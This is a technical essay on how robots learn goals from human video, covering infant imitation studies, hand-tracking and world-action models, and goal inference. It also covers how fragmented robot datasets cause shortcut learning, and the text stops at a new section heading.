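Suppose a man carrying a tray pushes a door open with his elbow and knocks a coat off its hook. Someone watching could learn his movement, its outcome, and his intention. The movement is the path of his body, including the elbow. The outcome is every change he caused, here an open door and a coat on the floor. The intention is what he was trying to do and why he did it that way. He wanted the door open, didn't want the coat on the floor, and used his elbow only because his hands were full.

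*What's Special about Human Imitation?* points out that an observer can see movements and end states but not intentions. Psychologists have studied whether infants infer intentions anyway.

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested 40 infants aged 18 months with five toys built in his laboratory, so that no child could have seen them. One was a dumbbell that could be pulled apart, and another was a loop that fitted over a prong. Some infants saw an adult complete each act three times. Others only saw the adult try and fail three times. For example, the adult dropped the loop to the left of the prong, then to the right, then below it. Each infant then had 20 seconds with the toy.

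| What the infants saw | Trials in which they did the act |
|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% |
| Three failed attempts | 80% |
| The adult handling the toy in some other way | 20% |
| No demonstration | 24% |

The infants who saw failures usually did the act in about five seconds, without much trial and error. Infants could also copy movements with no obvious aim. Nine of the ten who watched the adult handle the toys in arbitrary ways copied at least one of those actions.

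In a second experiment, 60 more infants watched either a person or a pair of mechanical pincers pull on the dumbbell and slip off the end without separating it. Afterwards, 60% of those who had watched the person pulled it apart, compared with 10% of those who had watched the machine. Meltzoff concluded that infants of this age attribute goals to people but not to machines.

Another explanation is that the failures taught the infants about the toys. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, repeated the first experiment with an extra group, who saw each toy before and after the act while a screen hid the act itself. These infants did the act in 48% of trials, close to the 54% for those who saw failed attempts. In a follow-up, infants who saw the parts of each toy held near each other for ten seconds did the act in 48% of trials, against 44%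 after failed attempts. The infants' first action was the right one in 60% of trials after a complete demonstration but only 32% after failed attempts, which is surprising if they already knew what the adult wanted.

Their groups had only ten infants each, though, and the 48% for the hidden act wasn't reliably different from the 25% for infants who had just watched an adult handle the toys. Infants who saw the hidden act's result also had information that the failed-attempt group didn't, so similar scores don't show that the two groups learned in the same way. Likewise, a robot that finishes a failed attempt may have learned only that loops usually go on hooks, and it would then get the goal wrong when a person wanted the loop somewhere else.

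### Copying an odd action only when it seems chosen

In another experiment, an adult switched on a light box by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. Gergely, Bekkering and Király argue in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* that infants copy an unfamiliar method only if it looks like the most sensible way to reach the goal. Some infants saw the adult do this with her hands free, and others saw her do it while holding a blanket around herself as if she were cold. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands used their own heads, but only 21% of those who had seen the blanket did. An adult who uses her head when her hands are free presumably has a reason to, whereas one holding a blanket does so because her hands are occupied. The infants' own hands were free, and all of them also tried touching the light by hand.

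A learner can interpret actions by their goals without attributing mental states to anyone. Gergely proposes in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that one-year-olds do this.

Infants who copy selectively may not be reasoning about the adult's goal. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012) suggests that the blanket occupying the adult's hands distracted them. The study first reproduced the original difference, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were not. But when infants had time to get used to seeing the adult with her hands occupied, 11 of 15 copied it. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) also found no evidence of rational inference. A third account holds that infants copy an action when their posture matches the adult's and the action has a visible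 effect. But Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) argue in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that the results behind this account have other explanations.

However infants decide what to copy, the experiment shows that to copy people selectively, a robot would have to account for what else the person could have done.

### Four routes from video to a policy

The least direct route uses human video only to pretrain the part of a network that processes images. Engineers then train the policy on robot demonstrations, and the goal comes from those demonstrations, with the ambiguity described earlier. The video can still help the robot recognise a half-open drawer or a hand on a handle. In their survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026) conclude that current models identify objects in such video more reliably than they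 interpret actions or the wearer's intent. Changing a single verb in a description, such as "take" to "put", can mislead them.

A second route learns a reward from video, and the robot then practises by trial and error to increase it. In a common version, a network $\phi$ turns images into lists of numbers, trained so that frames close together in a task get similar lists. The reward is higher when the robot's current image $o_t$ is closer to a picture of the goal:

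$$r_t=-\lVert \phi(o_t)-\phi(o_{\text{goal}})\rVert$$

The choice of picture sets this robot's goal. A cloned policy copies the demonstrator's actions, but this robot can choose its own movements to reproduce the outcome in the picture. However, the picture shows every outcome at once, including unintended ones such as a coat on the floor.

A third route infers "latent actions", which stand in for the missing robot commands. One network compares two frames and summarises the difference in a short code, and a second network has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the code:

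$$z_t=E(I_t,\,I_{t+k}),\qquad \hat I_{t+k}=D(I_t,\,z_t)$$

Because the code is short, it must mainly encode what changed. A policy learns to predict these codes, and a smaller set of robot data links them to real commands. But the code can represent any visible change, including a head turn or someone walking past. Any goal comes from the instruction that accompanies the clip.

The fourth route predicts what the robot's camera should show next. Sharma, Pathak and Gupta (2019), in *Third-Person Visual Imitation Learning via Decoupled Hierarchical Controller*, built an early version, which separates what to achieve from how to achieve it. One network takes two frames from a video of a person and the robot's current view, and generates an image of what the robot should see a little later. A second network predicts the joint angles that would produce that view. They trained the system on 8,260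 pairs of human and robot demonstrations.

The predicted picture serves as a sub-goal. By the distinction above, it shows the next outcome, translated into the robot's surroundings, although Sharma and colleagues describe producing it as inferring the person's intention. The network learns to make the same kind of change that happened in the person's video, whether or not the person meant it. World-action models also predict the next outcome, but they predict it from an instruction, so nobody has to demonstrate the task at run time.

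### Treating a hand as a gripper

The most direct method converts hand movements into robot actions. Kareer and colleagues used it to supplement robot data. *HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses it without robot data, training a separate policy for each task on about 30 minutes of video.

1. A person does the task wearing glasses that track the head and hands in 3D. Software treats the thumb and index finger as a gripper, with its position halfway between the fingertips.
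2. Software erases the person's arm from the image and draws a virtual gripper in its place.
3. It describes each hand and object with 29 numbers, which include its own position and orientation and those of both hands relative to it.
4. A flow-matching policy learns to predict the next stretch of hand movement from the edited image and these numbers. As extra practice, it also predicts how the objects will move.
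5. On the robot, the same policy receives the same kinds of input, with the real gripper in place of the hand.

The third step matters most. In a task where a robot watered flowers with two arms, a policy trained only on unedited human images succeeded in 7.5% of trials. Training on images of a robot instead, which removes the visual mismatch completely, raised success to only 32.5%. Adding the 29-number descriptions to the unedited human images raised it from 7.5% to 85%, and the full system reached 95%.

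HumanEgo averaged 92.5% over four tasks, with 40 trials of each. The robot had to water flowers, put a croissant on a plate, unstack and restack three cups, and turn a crank. Five other methods for learning from human video, given the same recordings, averaged between 1.9% and 45.0%.

HumanEgo also beat a policy trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation by 41 percentage points, but that policy was ACT, which has a different design. For a fairer comparison, the HumanEgo policy was trained separately on each kind of data for the croissant task. It succeeded in 95% of trials after 30 minutes of human video and 65% after 30 minutes of teleoperation. Part of this advantage comes from the number of demonstrations. Each took about 40 seconds by hand and about 60 by teleoperation, so 30 minutes yielded roughly 45 demonstrations instead of 30. The human demonstrations also covered a wider range of object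 positions and movements.

The policy receives no instruction, so people supply the goal by choosing which task to record and typing the names of the objects that the software should track. The policy then learns how hands move relative to those objects. The robot found the croissant wherever the croissant started, so the policy does more than replay a path, but it still learns to reproduce a movement. Wang, He and colleagues also changed the lighting, background, camera position and surrounding clutter, and the success rate stayed between 85% and about 91%. None of those changes called for a different action, so these tests measured the robot's skill rather than what goal it had learned.

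### A dropped cup and a box in the way

Two examples show how a person's movement, its outcome and the person's intention can differ. In the first, a person carrying a cup to a shelf drops it, and the recording ends with the cup on the floor. In the second, a person pushes a cereal box aside to reach a bowl, then puts the bowl on the table. The table shows what each design would learn from the unedited recordings.

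| Route | Dropped cup | Box in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained visual features | Nothing about what to do, since the actions come from robot data | The same |
| Learned reward, with the last frame as the goal | That the cup belongs on the floor | That the box's new position matters as much as the bowl's |
| Latent actions | To reproduce the fall | To move the box |
| Hand poses | To repeat the fumble | To move the box |
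| Predicted video | That a fall comes next | That the box moves next |

HumanEgo has a further difficulty with the cup. A hand hides whatever it is holding, so the software assumes that the object keeps the same position relative to the hand from the moment of the grasp, $t_0$:

$$T^{t}_{\text{object}}=T^{t}_{\text{hand}}\,\big(T^{t_0}_{\text{hand}}\big)^{-1}\,T^{t_0}_{\text{object}}$$

where each $T$ is a position and orientation. If the cup slips out of a closed hand, the training record still has it in the hand. The robot relies on the same assumption about its own gripper, so it can carry on to the shelf with nothing in it.

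One dropped cup among thousands of recordings would make little difference, and engineers can delete failed attempts, as Physical Intelligence did for the second stage of π0.5's training. Deleting them removes the kind of demonstration that Meltzoff's infants could learn from. People also often mark their mistakes aloud, but a robot trained on silent video doesn't get that cue. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* describes a test in which an adult flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!". Children pass if they copy only the second action.

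Deleting failed demonstrations doesn't help with the box, because the person succeeded. The mistake would show only if the box started somewhere harmless and the robot moved it anyway.

### Working out the goal before acting

*Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) directly addresses the box problem. In one example, a person moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. The person may have moved the crackers as part of the task, or just because they were in the way.

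Their method first tracks every object and splits the video into segments, each with one object moving. It notes which conditions became true in each segment, such as "crackers in storage". It then checks whether the move also cleared a path that another object took later. If a segment did both, the method asks which purpose better explains the path. For an object that went from $s$ to $q$ along the path $\xi$, the probability of that path given a purpose $g$ is

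$$P(\xi_{s\to q}\mid g)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\!\big(-C(\xi_{s\to q})-C(\xi^{*}_{q\to g})\big)}{\exp\!\big(-C(\xi^{*}_{s\to g})\big)}$$

Here $C$ is the cost of a path, such as its length, and a star marks the lowest-cost path that a planning program can find. The formula penalises wasted movement. Suppose the storage area starts 10 cm from the crackers, but the crackers have to move 30 cm to let the bowl past. A person who moves them 30 cm has wasted 20 cm if the aim was storage and nothing if the aim was to clear the way, so the method leaves storage out of the goal. If the storage area were 30 cm away and the bowl needed only 10 cm, the method would keep storage in the goal.

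Finally, the method drops any condition that only prepared for a later one. If someone puts a bowl on the stove to cook its contents and then serves it, "bowl on stove" isn't part of the goal. The output is a list of conditions that a separate planner can achieve in another kitchen with its own movements.

This method assumes that people pursue their goals efficiently given the constraints, the same assumption that Gergely, Bekkering and Király attributed to infants. It can work whether or not infants really make this assumption, as long as demonstrators usually act efficiently.

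Huang, Chao and colleagues tested it on 96 videos of people cooking in a mock kitchen. In every video, an object blocked one of the steps, and where the person moved it was sometimes part of the goal. They counted a test as a success only if the list of conditions was exactly right.

| Method | Goal exactly right |
|---|---|
| Everything true in the last frame | 0% |
| Every condition achieved along the way | 24% |
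| Best earlier method | 26% |
| Motion reasoning without the check for cleared paths | 29% |
| Full motion reasoning | 47% |

The full method still got more than half of the goals wrong, even though the researchers had left out videos with poor tracking. It can choose only from conditions that someone has written in advance. In one demonstration with a real robot, it correctly ignored a sugar box that the person had moved, because the box in the robot's kitchen was already out of the way.

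A dropped cup would be harder for the method to interpret, because it assumes that the demonstrator is trying to communicate the goal clearly. It explains each move as achieving an intended condition, clearing a path or both, and has no category for accidents.

### Head and eye movements as evidence of intent

A wearable camera adds a clue that third-person video lacks, because people turn their heads towards what they are about to use. In *ActiveScale*, Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2026) say this head movement reflects "task-driven visual intent". To teach a robot to move its main camera as well as its hands, they mounted the camera on a third arm and trained a modified π0.5 on over 1,000 hours of human and robot data. After fine-tuning on tasks such as taking a bottle out of a backpack, the model succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 30% for an ordinary π0.5 with the same fine-tuning.

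That gain combines several changes, including a short visual memory and training to estimate the camera's position. When Zhou and colleagues tested the mixed human and robot training separately, it helped overall but didn't change the success rate on one of the five tasks. The robot learns head movements the way it learns hand movements, by predicting them, so it can learn to look inside a bag without representing what the person hoped to find there.

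Eye tracking gives more precise evidence. *HEIR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 17 people wearing eye-tracking glasses as they asked a robot for help around the house. A vision-language model then had to infer what each person wanted.

| Input to the model, besides the request | Object locations correct | Plan exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's cameras | 54.9% | 63.5% |
| Robot's cameras and the person's | 71.1% | 72.4% |
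| Both, with the centre of the person's view marked | 71.4% | 75.1% |
| Both, with the person's measured gaze marked | 77.7% | 78.1% |

The person's camera made the largest difference to finding objects. Measured gaze raised location accuracy by about six points, while marking the centre of the view, in effect the head's direction, added almost nothing.

But these people were making requests, and someone who asks for a cup has good reason to look at it. Gaze during a demonstration may be harder to interpret. A person moving a cereal box might already be looking at the bowl behind it, which would suggest that the box was only an obstacle. A person who drops a cup might look at the shelf beforehand and at the floor afterwards. Repeating the mock-kitchen experiment with eye tracking would show whether gaze helps a program identify more than 47% of the goals. Gaze wouldn't resolve every case,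 because people also look at things to avoid knocking them over.

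## What robots have been shown to learn from human video

In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported a test of whether a robot could learn something new from videos of people. Kareer and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on four household tasks, each with one element that only the human videos showed. In one task, the robot recordings showed how to put eggs into cartons, but only the human videos showed how to sort them by colour.

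### Sorting eggs by colour

People wore a head camera and two wrist cameras while repeating each task for a total of three hours, or five for the eggs. Kareer and colleagues converted the hand tracks into robot-style actions and added short texts describing what each arm was doing. They then fine-tuned the model on equal parts human video and robot data from the most similar task. The model learned from both kinds of data to predict the next movements and the text of the next subtask.

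| Task | What only the human video showed | Robot data alone | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put spice bottles on a rack | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The bedroom used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table ("bussing") | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in two cartons | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows show the share of runs that succeeded, the third shows the share of items put in the right bin, and the last shows the sorting accuracy. Each figure comes from 20 to 40 runs, so the spice result is fairly reliable and the dresser result is less so.

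The egg task is the only one in which the videos introduced a new rule. Random placement would get about half the eggs right, so 57% is little better than chance. With human video, the robot also placed four more eggs correctly on average. The rise in accuracy would add only two or three correct eggs out of twelve, so the robot probably placed more eggs in total.

For the eggs and the dresser, human video worked nearly as well as a similar amount of data from the target robot. For bussing, human data alone reached 25%, against 65% for target-robot data. The 25% seems inconsistent with the 63% in the table, presumably because the two figures come from different set-ups. Human video helped with bussing much as 400 demonstrations from a different model of robot arm did. Both beat the baseline but did worse than data from the target robot.

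### What the planner and the arm each learned

For the spice and dresser tasks, Kareer and colleagues tried giving human data only to π0.5's subtask planner or only to the part that chooses movements. Neither version did as well as the one in which both parts received human data.

When human data was used only to train planning, the robot chose sensible subtasks but carried them out incorrectly. Told to "pick up the spice bottle", the arm sometimes went for a bottle already on the tray. Told to put the necklace in the jewellery box, it sometimes put it in the organiser. When human data was used only to train movement, the planner kept outputting "pick up spice bottle" long after the robot had picked one up.

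The person who wrote "pick up the spice bottle" meant one that still needed putting away. An arm pursuing the task's purpose would have had no reason to touch a bottle already on the tray. The full model did better, but it had also seen which bottles people reached for in that kitchen, so its success doesn't show that it had learned the purpose.

### Why broad robot pretraining seemed to matter

Kareer and colleagues conclude that transfer from human video emerges once a model's robot pretraining is diverse enough. They compared a vision-language model with no robot pretraining (0%), versions pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the combinations of scene and task in their data for the target robots, and the full π0.5, which had also learned from other kinds of robot. They fine-tuned each one with and without human video. The human video brought no benefit at 0% and 25%, but clearly helped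 at 75% and 100%. Pretraining on other robots increased the benefit further.

Beyond 50%, more pretraining didn't make policies without human video better at sorting eggs, yet the benefit of adding human video kept growing. This is evidence against the explanation that the weaker versions handled objects too badly for a better understanding of the task to show in their scores. However, versions with more diverse pretraining probably also had more of it, so the experiment can't separate diversity from quantity.

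Kareer and colleagues suggest that diverse pretraining leads the network to represent human and robot data similarly. To check, they averaged 200 of the network's outputs for each observation and plotted the averages with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The human and robot points formed separate clouds without robot pretraining, and the clouds overlapped more as pretraining became more diverse.

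This is weak evidence for the explanation. t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so overlap on the plot doesn't measure similarity. Kareer and colleagues say the averaged outputs correspond roughly to the task, so similar text labels might account for some of the overlap. The plots also show only that overlap and transfer increased together.

Later work suggests that transfer doesn't depend on this overlap. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, trained a VLA and a world-action model (WAM) on increasing amounts of human video while holding the robot data fixed. Both models improved, but the distance between the average human and robot features, relative to the spread within each group, shrank in the VLA and not consistently in the WAM. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *EGOWAM*, found the reverse in smaller policies. Cloning alone kept human and robot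 data apart, while also training the policy to predict changes in the scene brought them together. Even complete overlap would show only that a network treats a hand and a gripper alike, not that it represents the person's goal.

### What improves with more hours of video

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, pretrained a VLA on up to 20,854 hours of egocentric video with hand tracks. They then fine-tuned it on five tasks for a robot with 22-jointed hands, such as sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe. The error $L$ in predicting people's hand movements in held-out video closely followed

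$$L=0.024-0.003\ln D$$

where $D$ is the amount of human video. Zheng and colleagues give $D$ in hours, but the formula then yields a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. It would make sense if $D$ were in thousands of hours. In either unit, doubling the video lowers the error by about 0.002. The robot's average task score rose along with the amount of video, from 0.30 to 0.71 out of 1.

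Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, trained a WAM on up to 50,000 hours of human video, then fine-tuned it on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. In scenes like those in the robot demonstrations, success stayed between 87% and 89% however much human video the model had seen. More video improved success in scenes with random backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights. *LAPT-Scale* (2026) reports a similar trend on real robots, with latent actions (the inferred codes described in the previous section) instead of hand tracks.

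| Study | Model | Human video, from → to | Measure | Result, from → to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | VLA | 1,000 → 20,000 hours | Real task score | 0.30 → 0.71 |
| Ma and colleagues | WAM | 100 → 50,000 hours | Success in randomised simulated scenes | 21.5% → 42.9% |
| Yuan and colleagues | VLA | About 19 → 1,850 hours | Simulated success | 38.3% → 43.8% |
| Yuan and colleagues | WAM | About 19 → 1,850 hours | Simulated success | 39.6% → 45.4% |
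| *LAPT-Scale* | VLA | 1,000 → 5,000 hours | Real success | 63.3% → 85.0% |

The variety of tasks in the video matters as well as the number of hours. Ma and colleagues compared two series of datasets that grew into the same 5,000-hour collection. One covered all 2,288 tasks from the start, while the other began with 62 tasks and added more as it grew. Success rose more steeply in the second series. Since both series ended with the same data, this mainly means that 100 hours of varied video prepared a robot better than 100 hours of narrow video.

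In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, human video improved predictions of where the robot's wrist would move, but didn't consistently improve predictions of how the wrist would turn or the fingers would bend. Zheng and colleagues' formula combines wrist and finger errors, so it could hide a similar difference. Pretraining on finger movements still mattered for their robot, which did poorly without it.

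The clearest practical gain is robustness. Ma and colleagues' model succeeded in 27 of 40 runs on a real robot with an unfamiliar tablecloth or lighting, while the same model without human video succeeded in one. But these runs, like HumanEgo's tests with new lighting and backgrounds, measure the robot's skill rather than its goal.

### Predicting the action or predicting the scene

The studies disagree about whether VLAs or WAMs make better use of human video. Yuan and colleagues conclude that WAMs do better when human video is scarce and that VLAs gain more as the amount grows. With a hundred times more human video, the VLA's error in predicting wrist position fell by 20.2% on real-robot data and 14.6% in simulation, compared with 18.8% and 9.6% for the WAM. But their success rates rose by similar amounts, 5.5 percentage points for the VLA and 5.8 for the WAM. Each figure is based on 240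 runs, so these gains could be partly chance.

Li, Yin and colleagues make a stronger case for predicting the scene. They trained a separate small policy for each of three two-armed tasks on real robots, using human video and 300 to 360 robot demonstrations per task, and ran 1,800 trials. With cloning alone, adding human video made the robot worse at placing a cup on a saucer and at folding a shirt. People tended to hold the cup sideways, and the robot tried to copy a grip that its gripper couldn't manage.

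The same video helped when the policy also had to predict how the scene would change, but the choice of prediction target mattered.

- Future images helped little.
- Abstract image features from DINO, a pretrained vision network, helped most with unfamiliar objects and scenes.
- The 3D movement of points in the scene, with the camera's own movement removed, helped most in familiar conditions.

For the cup task, Li, Yin and colleagues also compared policies that learned different things from the human video. Learning only the movement of points worked better than learning only the hand actions, and learning both worked best. In unfamiliar scenes, though, the points-only policy's advantage over the actions-only policy was a single success, with one in ten runs compared with none.

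Ma and colleagues' results seem to suggest the opposite, but they agree with Li, Yin and colleagues' results that predicting how the future will look isn't enough, and that an explicit record of movement helps, whether of hands or of objects. Ma and colleagues pretrained two versions of a WAM on 1,000 hours of human video. One learned to predict only the video, and the other also learned to predict hand movements for about half of it. After the same fine-tuning, the success rate in scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds was 13.0% for the first version and 34.8% for the second. The model predicts compressed images, which Li, Yin and colleagues also found to be a weak target.

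It is still unclear whether cloned hand movements are useful without a second prediction task. Zheng and colleagues got large gains from them, but with a pretrained vision-language model and far more video. How people behave on camera also matters. Human video also helped cloning when Li, Yin and colleagues' demonstrator copied the robot's viewpoint and grip. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) notes that most human videos used alongside robot data are staged to resemble robot behaviour. Using 28 hours of more natural video, the researchers found that differences between human and robot movement hindered transfer even when hand tracking was accurate, unless parts of the network specialised in humans or robots.

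Robots also seem to be limited in what they can learn from human video. Li, Yin and colleagues' policies got better at using familiar skills with new objects and in new places but didn't learn new movements. For example, a shirt-folding policy couldn't learn to fold shorts from human video.

### Does the goal come from the video or the label?

Egg sorting comes closest to showing that a robot learned a purpose from video. Kareer and colleagues ran the egg policy without its planner, so the arm received no text instructions about where each egg should go. The part of the model that predicts movements must therefore have learned to match egg colours to cartons, probably from people's hand movements.

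But the robot didn't have to infer what people were trying to do. Someone at the company chose the rule, asked operators to follow it repeatedly for five hours, and had text added to each step. Even without the text, the choice of what to film would have supplied much of the goal. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that editing also helps, since both of their models learned more from clips that each contained one complete action than from unsplit recordings.

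The rule the robot learned may also be narrower than the purpose of the task. In the test, white eggs belonged in the left carton and brown eggs in the right. If the videos always used the same sides, they fit "white left, brown right" and "keep the colours together" equally well. Starting a run with three brown eggs already in the left carton would show which rule the robot had learned.

Some results suggest that the text paired with human videos matters. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) reports that adding machine-written descriptions of the videos improved robots' ability to follow instructions and perform unseen tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that detailed captions gave lower prediction errors than two-word captions, such as a verb and an object. But a detailed caption also describes more of the coming movement, so it could reduce the error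 without giving the model any information about the purpose.

In other results, more of the benefit comes from the video itself. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) uses task labels only to choose which videos to pair, and its method kept most of its benefit when half of the labels were mixed up. A policy can also ignore the label it is given. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) found that a policy trained with only a task label gave almost no attention to the label's words, whereas one trained with detailed descriptions of movements did attend to the descriptions.

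Researchers have rarely trained robots on human video without any language instructions. The "action-free" human videos in *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) have no movement labels, but they have the same instructions as the matching robot demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues leave videos with neither labels nor instructions to future work.

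A picture can also supply the goal. Ma and colleagues built a second model, HumanWAM-Goal, that receives an image of the desired result. Adding 45,938 hours of human video to a fixed 14,618 hours of robot data raised its average success on 20 real tasks from 20.0% to 30.5%, without any demonstrations of those tasks. In demos after further training, the robot swapped the bins it used for toy cars and plush toys when the picture was changed. It also followed pictures that showed human hands.

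These demonstrations pass a kind of counterfactual test, but Ma and colleagues give no success rates for them. A person still had to supply the goal. In training, the goal picture was a later frame from the same recording, whether or not anyone had intended what it showed.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

The egg task would be a good place to start, because the researchers can reverse the sides. Only the human data would differ between robots; every robot would receive the same robot data, with no mention of colour, and the same test prompt, "put the eggs away". The planner would be running so that the labels could influence the arm.

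| Human data | If words supply the rule | If movements supply the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting video with correct labels | Sorts | Sorts |
| Same video, with "move an egg" as every label | About 50% correct | Sorts |
| Correct labels for the planner, no hand movements | Sorts | About 50% correct |
| Movements put white eggs left, labels say right | White eggs go right | White eggs go left |

Half of the robots would learn the rule with the sides reversed, in case the model already favoured one side. Researchers would score only the eggs that the robot placed, so that clumsiness didn't count as bad sorting. They would also record the planner's text, because in the third row the planner might write the right instruction and the arm might fail to follow it, as happened with the spice bottles.

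*Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) includes a related control that shuffles the frames within each human clip but keeps the clip's label. Adding this control here would show whether the robot needed to see the movement in order or needed only the label and the objects.

This experiment would show where the rule came from, but not whether the robot had learned the purpose of a movement. Testing that requires a scene in which copying the movement would defeat its purpose. Suppose that in half of the unlabelled videos, a cereal box blocks the right-hand carton, and the person slides the box to the right, out of the way. In the other half, the box isn't in the way and the person leaves it alone.

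In the test, the box would block the left-hand carton instead. A robot that had learned to clear a path would slide the box left, because sliding it right would block the other carton. A robot that had copied the movement would slide it right. The robot data would need to include pushing objects in both directions, since otherwise a failure might only mean that the robot hadn't learned to push left. Researchers would also run the test with the box beside the left-hand carton but not blocking it, to check that the robot didn't move it.

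## Demonstration data that rules out the wrong goal

A new demonstration helps to separate the intended goal from a rival only if the two goals call for different actions in it. The cup-shelving robot's recordings, for example, fit both goal A (use the left shelf) and goal D (use the emptier shelf), because the books are always on the right. The amount by which they favour A over D is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{recordings}\mid A)}{P(\text{recordings}\mid D)}=\sum_i \log\frac{\pi_A(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_D(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

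where $\pi_A(a\mid s)$ is the probability that someone pursuing A would take action $a$ in scene $s$. While the books stay on the right, every term is zero, and a thousand recordings favour A no more than one does. But if the person moves the books to the left shelf and still puts the cup there, a single recording can nearly settle the matter.

The same applies to shortcuts. Gerigk and colleagues note that more data reduces them only when it introduces the relevant variation.

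### Fragmented datasets

Large robot datasets often lack such cases because they combine many small collections. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Several well-known policies were trained on these sub-datasets. Only 165 of their 182,158 tasks appear in more than one sub-dataset. Most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks, and scenes and camera positions vary little within each. Xing and colleagues call this fragmentation.

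In a simulator, researchers told three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to "put the spoon on the towel", a task from one of its sub-datasets. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from another sub-dataset.

To analyse the problem, write $u$ for what should determine the action, such as the instruction, and $v$ for what shouldn't, such as the camera angle. Suppose that two equally large sub-datasets have no value of $u$ or $v$ in common, and that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each. Xing and colleagues measure the correlation between them as mutual information, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

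$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4},\qquad C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

Here $C$ is the total variety inside the sub-datasets, in bits. The formula follows in two steps.

1. The camera angle reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from, and nothing else about the task. That is one bit, so $I(u,v)=1$.
2. The entropy of $u$ over the whole dataset is its average entropy within the sub-datasets, plus one bit for which sub-dataset it is. The same holds for $v$, so $H(u)+H(v)=C/2+2$.

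If each sub-dataset has one task and one camera angle, $C=0$ and the correlation is 1, so the angle completely identifies the task. If each has two equally common tasks and two equally common angles, $C=4$ and the correlation is 0.5.

However, the mutual information stays at one bit as $C$ grows, because the policy can still tell from the camera angle which half of the tasks to choose from. Extra variety only makes that bit a smaller share of what the policy has to know.

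Overlap between the sub-datasets can reduce the mutual information itself. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit of $(4-S)/(C+4-S)$ on the correlation, where $S$ runs from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap. But their proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose one sub-dataset contains 99% cups and 99% left-hand views, and the other contains 99% bowls and 99% right-hand views. Every value appears in both, so $S=4$ and the formula gives a correlation of zero, but the actual correlation is about 0.86. Adding a few recordings in the other laboratory's style would therefore reduce the correlation much less than the formula suggests.

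### Varying the camera angle in LIBERO

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas on LIBERO's Spatial tasks, in which a robot moves a bowl from various starting places to a plate. They removed the second bowl to simplify the scenes. The training data had two sub-datasets, each with its own starting places and its own range of camera angles, and 200 demonstrations per task. For the test, they swapped the camera ranges between the two sets of starting places. People watched the runs and scored each one 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for ambiguous behaviour and 0 for an attempt at the requested task, whether or not it succeeded.

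They trained Diffusion Policy, which receives no instructions, and two VLAs, a small one called MiniVLA and a pretrained π0. Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset reduced the shortcut in all three policies, as did moving the two ranges closer together. Success in the swapped scenes rose from zero, but only after the shortcut had begun to weaken. More starting places helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, perhaps because a policy without instructions has less information about which parts of the image matter.

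Xing and colleagues chose the angles to find the point where each policy's behaviour changed, so the experiments are good evidence about the direction of the effect, but not about how much variety a real dataset needs.

### Bridging demonstrations

The researchers recorded 20 demonstrations of a real robot arm putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from a left-hand camera, and 20 of it doing the same with a snack bag, all from a right-hand camera. Both bags were on the table every time. They fine-tuned π0 on these demonstrations, then asked it to move each bag while using the other camera, with ten trials per condition.

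| Training data | Shortcut score | Success in new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object links the two sub-datasets because it appears in both. If it makes up half of each camera's recordings, the mutual information between camera and task falls from 1 bit to 0.5, and the scaled correlation falls from 1 to 0.4. Adding a different new object for each camera would take the same effort, but the mutual information would stay at 1 bit and the correlation would fall only to 0.67. The experiment didn't include that comparison, so some of the gain could come from having more recordings.

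The bridge doesn't rule out every wrong goal. A policy could still fit all the recordings by learning "from the left, fetch the third object when asked, and otherwise fetch the tissue bag". π0 didn't learn this rule. Once it had to use the instruction for some choices, it apparently used the instruction for the others too.

### When more variety makes things worse

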